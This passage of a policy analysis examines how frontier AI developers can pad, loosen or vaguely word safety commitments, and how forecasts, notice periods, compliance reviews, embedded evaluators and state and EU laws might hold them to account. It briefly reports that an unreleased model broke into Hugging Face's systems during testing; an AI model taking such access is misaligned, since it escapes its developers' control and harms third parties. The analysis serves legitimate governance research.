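Misreporting doesn't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if the company publishes the probability it believes. A company that expects to succeed 95% of the time but publishes 60% worsens its expected score from about 0.05 to 0.17. Honest reporting is therefore the company's best strategy, as it is under the pay scheme that rewards accurate targets.

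A company can get a good score by setting easy goals. If it sets only trivial goals and gives each a 99% chance, it can expect a score of about 0.01, while a company that honestly gives its goals a 60% chance can expect 0.24. Ranking companies by their scores would therefore encourage easy goals. The score is useful for judging whether a company's probabilities are believable. If they are, the probabilities show how ambitious its goals were.

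A company also influences the result it is forecasting. If it gives a goal a 30% chance, its penalty is 0.49 if it succeeds and only 0.09 if it fails, so the score alone would reward it for failing. Companies can avoid this problem by choosing goals they are more likely than not to meet. Dishonest forecasts can also go unnoticed in a short record, though six straight successes at a published 60% would already look suspicious. A company that publishes 60% when it expects 95% has a 74% chance of meeting six unrelated goals in a row, compared with about 5% for a company that publishes 60% honestly.

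Anthropic's roadmap shows why someone other than the company needs to judge the results. If "highly confident" means 95% and "moderate confidence" means 65%, the four February goals with stated confidence have an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.06 if the constitution goal counts as met and 0.14 if it counts as missed. Both are better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time, but counting that one disputed goal as missed more than doubles Anthropic's score.

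A baseline of what a company already does stops it from presenting old work as new. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they changed their behaviour because of it. They also want each commitment to specify what evidence would show that the company had fulfilled it. A baseline written at the start would be more reliable than one reconstructed six months later, when the company knows which version makes it look best.

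Staff can still pad the baseline, and leaders may pass on the padded figure in good faith. A government could reduce this problem by collecting a second, confidential forecast, as Japan's finance ministry does with company profits. A company that gave the public a forecast of 60% and the government a forecast of 90% would at least have to explain the difference.

### Restricting changes

A notice period makes it harder for a company to lower a target at the last minute. If Anthropic had needed to announce any loosening 90 days before it took effect, the change it made to its security standard on 14 May 2025 would have started on 12 August. It would have had to meet the older, stricter standard for the first 82 days after it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also revised its threshold for AI research on 8 July 2026. Under the same rule, its next assessment, which covered the period up to 15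 July, would have had to use the old wording.

A ban on loosening a rule while a model is in testing would have a similar effect, but large developers are testing models most of the time. If a company releases a major model every 60 days and tests each for 45, it has only 15 days in every 60 to loosen a rule. If the tests overlap, it may have none. It would be more practical to judge each model by the framework that applied when its training began. The company could then revise the framework at any time, but only for later models.

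Neither rule stops a company from loosening a commitment before it has to act on it. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before any model needed the safeguards in question, so a three-month notice period would only have given critics time to object. A company can also reinterpret a rule without changing its text, as Google did when it called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental".

A change log with reasons helps outsiders notice when a company loosens a commitment, but doesn't prevent it. The log of Anthropic's roadmap had twelve dated entries between April and October 2026, and some record decisions that a company might prefer to hide, such as a postponed deadline. But companies write their own logs, and Zhu found that they often leave out changes that weaken a commitment. A comparison of the old and new versions that marks every changed word is harder to bias, and software can produce one in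 seconds.

The notice period should apply only to changes that loosen a commitment, since nobody benefits if a company has to wait three months to add a safeguard. Someone then has to decide which changes count as loosening. In May 2026, Anthropic redefined its weapons threshold in a way that made it harder to reach in one respect and easier in another, so the company and its critics could each have classified the change to suit themselves. One solution is to apply the notice period to any change that would relax the rules for at least one possible model.

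The main objection to strict rules for changing commitments is Karnofsky's, that a company bound by rigid rules will sometimes have to do something unhelpful. An exception could allow faster changes if an outside body agreed that the old rule was increasing the danger. Strict rules for changing commitments may also make companies promise less to begin with, because people accept commitments more readily when they can leave them freely.

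### Standards and reviews from outside

If an outside body sets the threshold, the company can't set it low. Murphy's work on executives' bonuses supports this. But a standards body needs to know how to measure danger and how much of it is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier AI and cover systems built for narrow tasks, and that scientists have not reached a stable consensus about the newer systems.

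A company can also try to influence an outside standard. California's law asks developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If the leading companies all use undemanding tests, those tests can become the consensus.

A more modest approach is to let companies write their own frameworks and have outsiders check whether they follow them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, call this a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. A compliance review makes generous grading harder, and gentle testing too if reviewers can examine the tests. It doesn't prevent low targets, since a company that promises two rounds of tests a year and runs two will pass.

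The evidence comes mostly from other industries. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. But employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or benefit financially from a model's release. Reviewers also want to keep their clients, especially when the reviewer is a small firm that gets much of its income from one large AI company.

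Choosing the reviewer is difficult too. The four largest accounting firms have long experience of compliance work and of handling confidential information but know little about frontier AI. Organisations such as METR know the models well but had not conducted compliance reviews when Homewood and colleagues compared the two groups. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining them, though this would be expensive and could leave it unclear who was responsible for a mistake.

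Vague promises are the easiest way to game a review. Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before some decisions. No reviewer could find the company in breach of that. Homewood and colleagues recommend stating conditions instead, such as which test results would require the company to consult an expert. Reviewers can also turn a framework into specific checks. For example, a promise to test models regularly could become a check for a dated test report on every model released that year. If reviewers also had to publish the promises they found too vague to check, companies would gain less from vagueness.

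A company can also commission a weak review and still truthfully say that an independent reviewer examined its compliance. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company announces that a review took place but publishes none of the findings and delays nothing as a result. In the most demanding version, it publishes a summary every year and holds back certain work until it complies in key areas.

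### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with equipment the company provides, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed range of work.

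Evaluators inside a company can see how it prepared a test as well as the final score. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model miss dangers that arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. It gives the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but an unreleased model did cause the break-in.

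Such evaluators could also measure slack, which is hard for other outsiders to do, by reading project schedules and asking engineers when they expect to finish. They would need to do this when the company sets the goal, because people easily misremember what they expected once they know the result.

#### Limits on what evaluators can publish

Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. OpenAI's evaluators publish independently too, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Even a short delay could matter if it moved a critical report from the week before a model's release to the week after.

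Every evaluator could disclose, without revealing any secrets, whether a company's redactions hid anything important to the evaluation's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered models used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with METR's statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR disclosed much heavier redactions in its later assessment of Anthropic's research speed, so readers at least knew that they couldn't check that conclusion.

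#### Whether the evaluators are independent

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks this isn't enough. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can end its access at any time.

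Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings. METR's access depends on Anthropic's goodwill, which could discourage METR from criticising the company. So far METR has been willing to disagree in public, as it did over Anthropic's August report. A harder test would be a finding that required Anthropic to delay a profitable model.

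Access alone isn't enough. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face was in early discussions about becoming one of Anthropic's evaluators.

### Laws that hold companies to their own words

Laws in California, New York and Illinois let large developers write their own frameworks and penalise developers that break them. The laws cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models use more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. The European Union's AI Act instead imposes general duties on developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to fulfil those duties, partly by writing a framework.

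| Law | Rule on changing a framework | Maximum penalty | Regular outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, framework duties from January 2028 | Same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Every year from 2028 |
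| EU AI Act and code of practice | Under the code, keep a change log with reasons and send each new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fixed annual audit |

The state rules let companies report changes to their frameworks after making them. A company in California can loosen its framework, release a model the next day and explain the change nearly a month later. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define a "material modification", so a company might treat a loosening as too minor to justify in public, though it would risk a penalty if the state's attorney general disagreed.

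None of the state laws sets a minimum level for thresholds. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including how it defines its thresholds. The slightly stricter version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them.

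The laws also differ in how freely a company can set its own schedule. Developers in all three states must send the government summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. A developer in California can specify another reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois a state office must agree to it. New York's Department of Financial Services also has broad powers to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use these powers to require clearer thresholds.

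#### Audits in Illinois

The audit in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Illinois General Assembly, covers compliance with the law's section on frameworks, including the company's duty to follow its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material failure to comply. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

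These rules address some of the conflicts of interest that Homewood and colleagues describe. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. There may also be few organisations that qualify. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence.

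According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits, starting in 2030, of companies' compliance with their own safety protocols. The final law requires companies only to describe how they use outside assessors.

#### Penalties and misleading statements

Legislators also reduced the penalties. California cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For the smallest company the laws cover, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $10 billion up to $300 million.

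The European Commission can fine a company that breaks its own framework only if it shows that the company failed in its duties under the AI Act, though it can take promises under the code into account when it sets the fine. A company can also refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and try to show that it complies with the Act in another way.

All three state laws separately prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. These prohibitions could make published probabilities more useful. A company that announced a 60% chance of meeting a safety goal while its internal documents gave 95% might be making a misleading statement, even if it met the goal. An honest company that missed a goal it had given a 90% chance would be protected. The law would then penalize dishonest forecasts instead of missed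 targets, as it must to avoid encouraging companies to pad their targets.

Enforcement would depend on the state finding the internal forecast. California protects certain employees who report violations, but mainly those whose work concerns the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who knew that a deadline included three months of slack might not qualify.

#### Whether penalties have weakened promises

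In theory, a heavier penalty for missing a target leads a company to choose an easier target. A $1 million penalty should have little effect on a company that would lose far more by delaying a model, although bad publicity and investor lawsuits could add to the penalty. So the state laws are unlikely to make companies much more cautious about what they promise, or to deter a company with a strong commercial reason to break its framework.

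The best comparison so far is between OpenAI's voluntary and legal frameworks. The legal one has equally strict thresholds but vaguer consequences. This fits the worry only partly, and it concerns one company. Anthropic also wrote a separate framework for California's SB 53 in December 2025. A company with two frameworks can loosen the voluntary one without having to justify the change under that law.

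The timing of Anthropic's largest loosening, version 3.0 of its scaling policy, is inconclusive evidence for the worry. It came 54 days after SB 53 took effect, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for the revision in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law. The vaguer wording that xAI and Google DeepMind adopted shortly before the signing is also inconclusive.

In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High for cyberattacks, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI said it had complied because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The ambiguous wording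 helped OpenAI defend itself, which gives other companies a reason to keep their own frameworks ambiguous.

SB 53 can also miss incidents when no company is trying to avoid its rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while still in testing, and that the law's disclosure rules did not cover the incident. OpenAI disclosed it anyway and asked California to extend the law to models in training. OpenAI had once opposed the law, but it was the first major developer to request changes to it. The request suggests that companies do not always want weaker rules, although a stronger law would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

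### Rewriting Anthropic's security goal

One of the open goals on Anthropic's roadmap concerns a confidential list of security improvements. By 1 July 2027, the company "will aim to achieve a strong majority of them". A more demanding version might read as follows, with invented figures because the real list is secret:

> By 1 July 2027, we will complete at least 32 of the 40 unfinished improvements on the list we gave our outside reviewer on 1 January, including all ten that the reviewer considers most important. With our present staff and plans, we expect to complete 26. We give ourselves a 65% chance of reaching 32. An improvement is complete when the reviewer's testers have tried for five working days to defeat it and failed. The reviewer will decide the count and publish it by 31 July. We will not remove or weaken an item without the reviewer's agreement and 90 days' notice, and we will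 also report our result against the original list.

| Way to make the goal easy | Under the current wording | Under the new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Set it low | Outsiders can't see how long the list is or how much Anthropic had already done | Anthropic counts only unfinished work and publishes what it expects to achieve |
| Lower it later | Anthropic can change the list | Changes need notice and the reviewer's agreement, and the original list still counts |
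| Test gently | Anthropic doesn't say how it will test the improvements | Outside testers try to defeat each one |
| Grade generously | Anthropic decides what "achieve" and "a strong majority" mean | The reviewer counts towards a fixed number |

The fixed list matters because a company can make a majority easier to reach by adding easy items. If it had finished 20 of 40 improvements and then added and completed 20 simple ones, it could report 40 out of 60, or 67%, without finishing any more of the original list. Anthropic added two areas to its list in October 2026. The additions may well have made the goal harder, but outsiders can't tell.

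The new version would be more expensive. Testing 40 improvements for five days each takes 200 working days, so the reviewer would need several teams and couldn't leave the work until June. The tests would also have to vary. For example, a new procedure for checking visitors to a data centre would need a different kind of test from a change to how staff log in. The reviewer would have to agree on these tests in January, before anyone knew which ones Anthropic was likely to fail.

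Anthropic could still game the new wording. Its engineers might tell the reviewer that they expected to complete 26 improvements when they expected 34, or the company might fill the list with trivial items and choose a reviewer who was unlikely to object. A reviewer with access to internal schedules could check the engineers' estimate, and the ten compulsory items limit how much of the list could be trivial. The company's 65% estimate would also count towards its forecasting record, so repeated understatement would eventually show.

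The wording also allows Anthropic to change its plans. If a new kind of attack appeared in March, Anthropic could immediately move its security staff to deal with it. It could ask the reviewer to accept the new work in place of an item on the list, but it would still have to report how many of the original 40 items it had finished.
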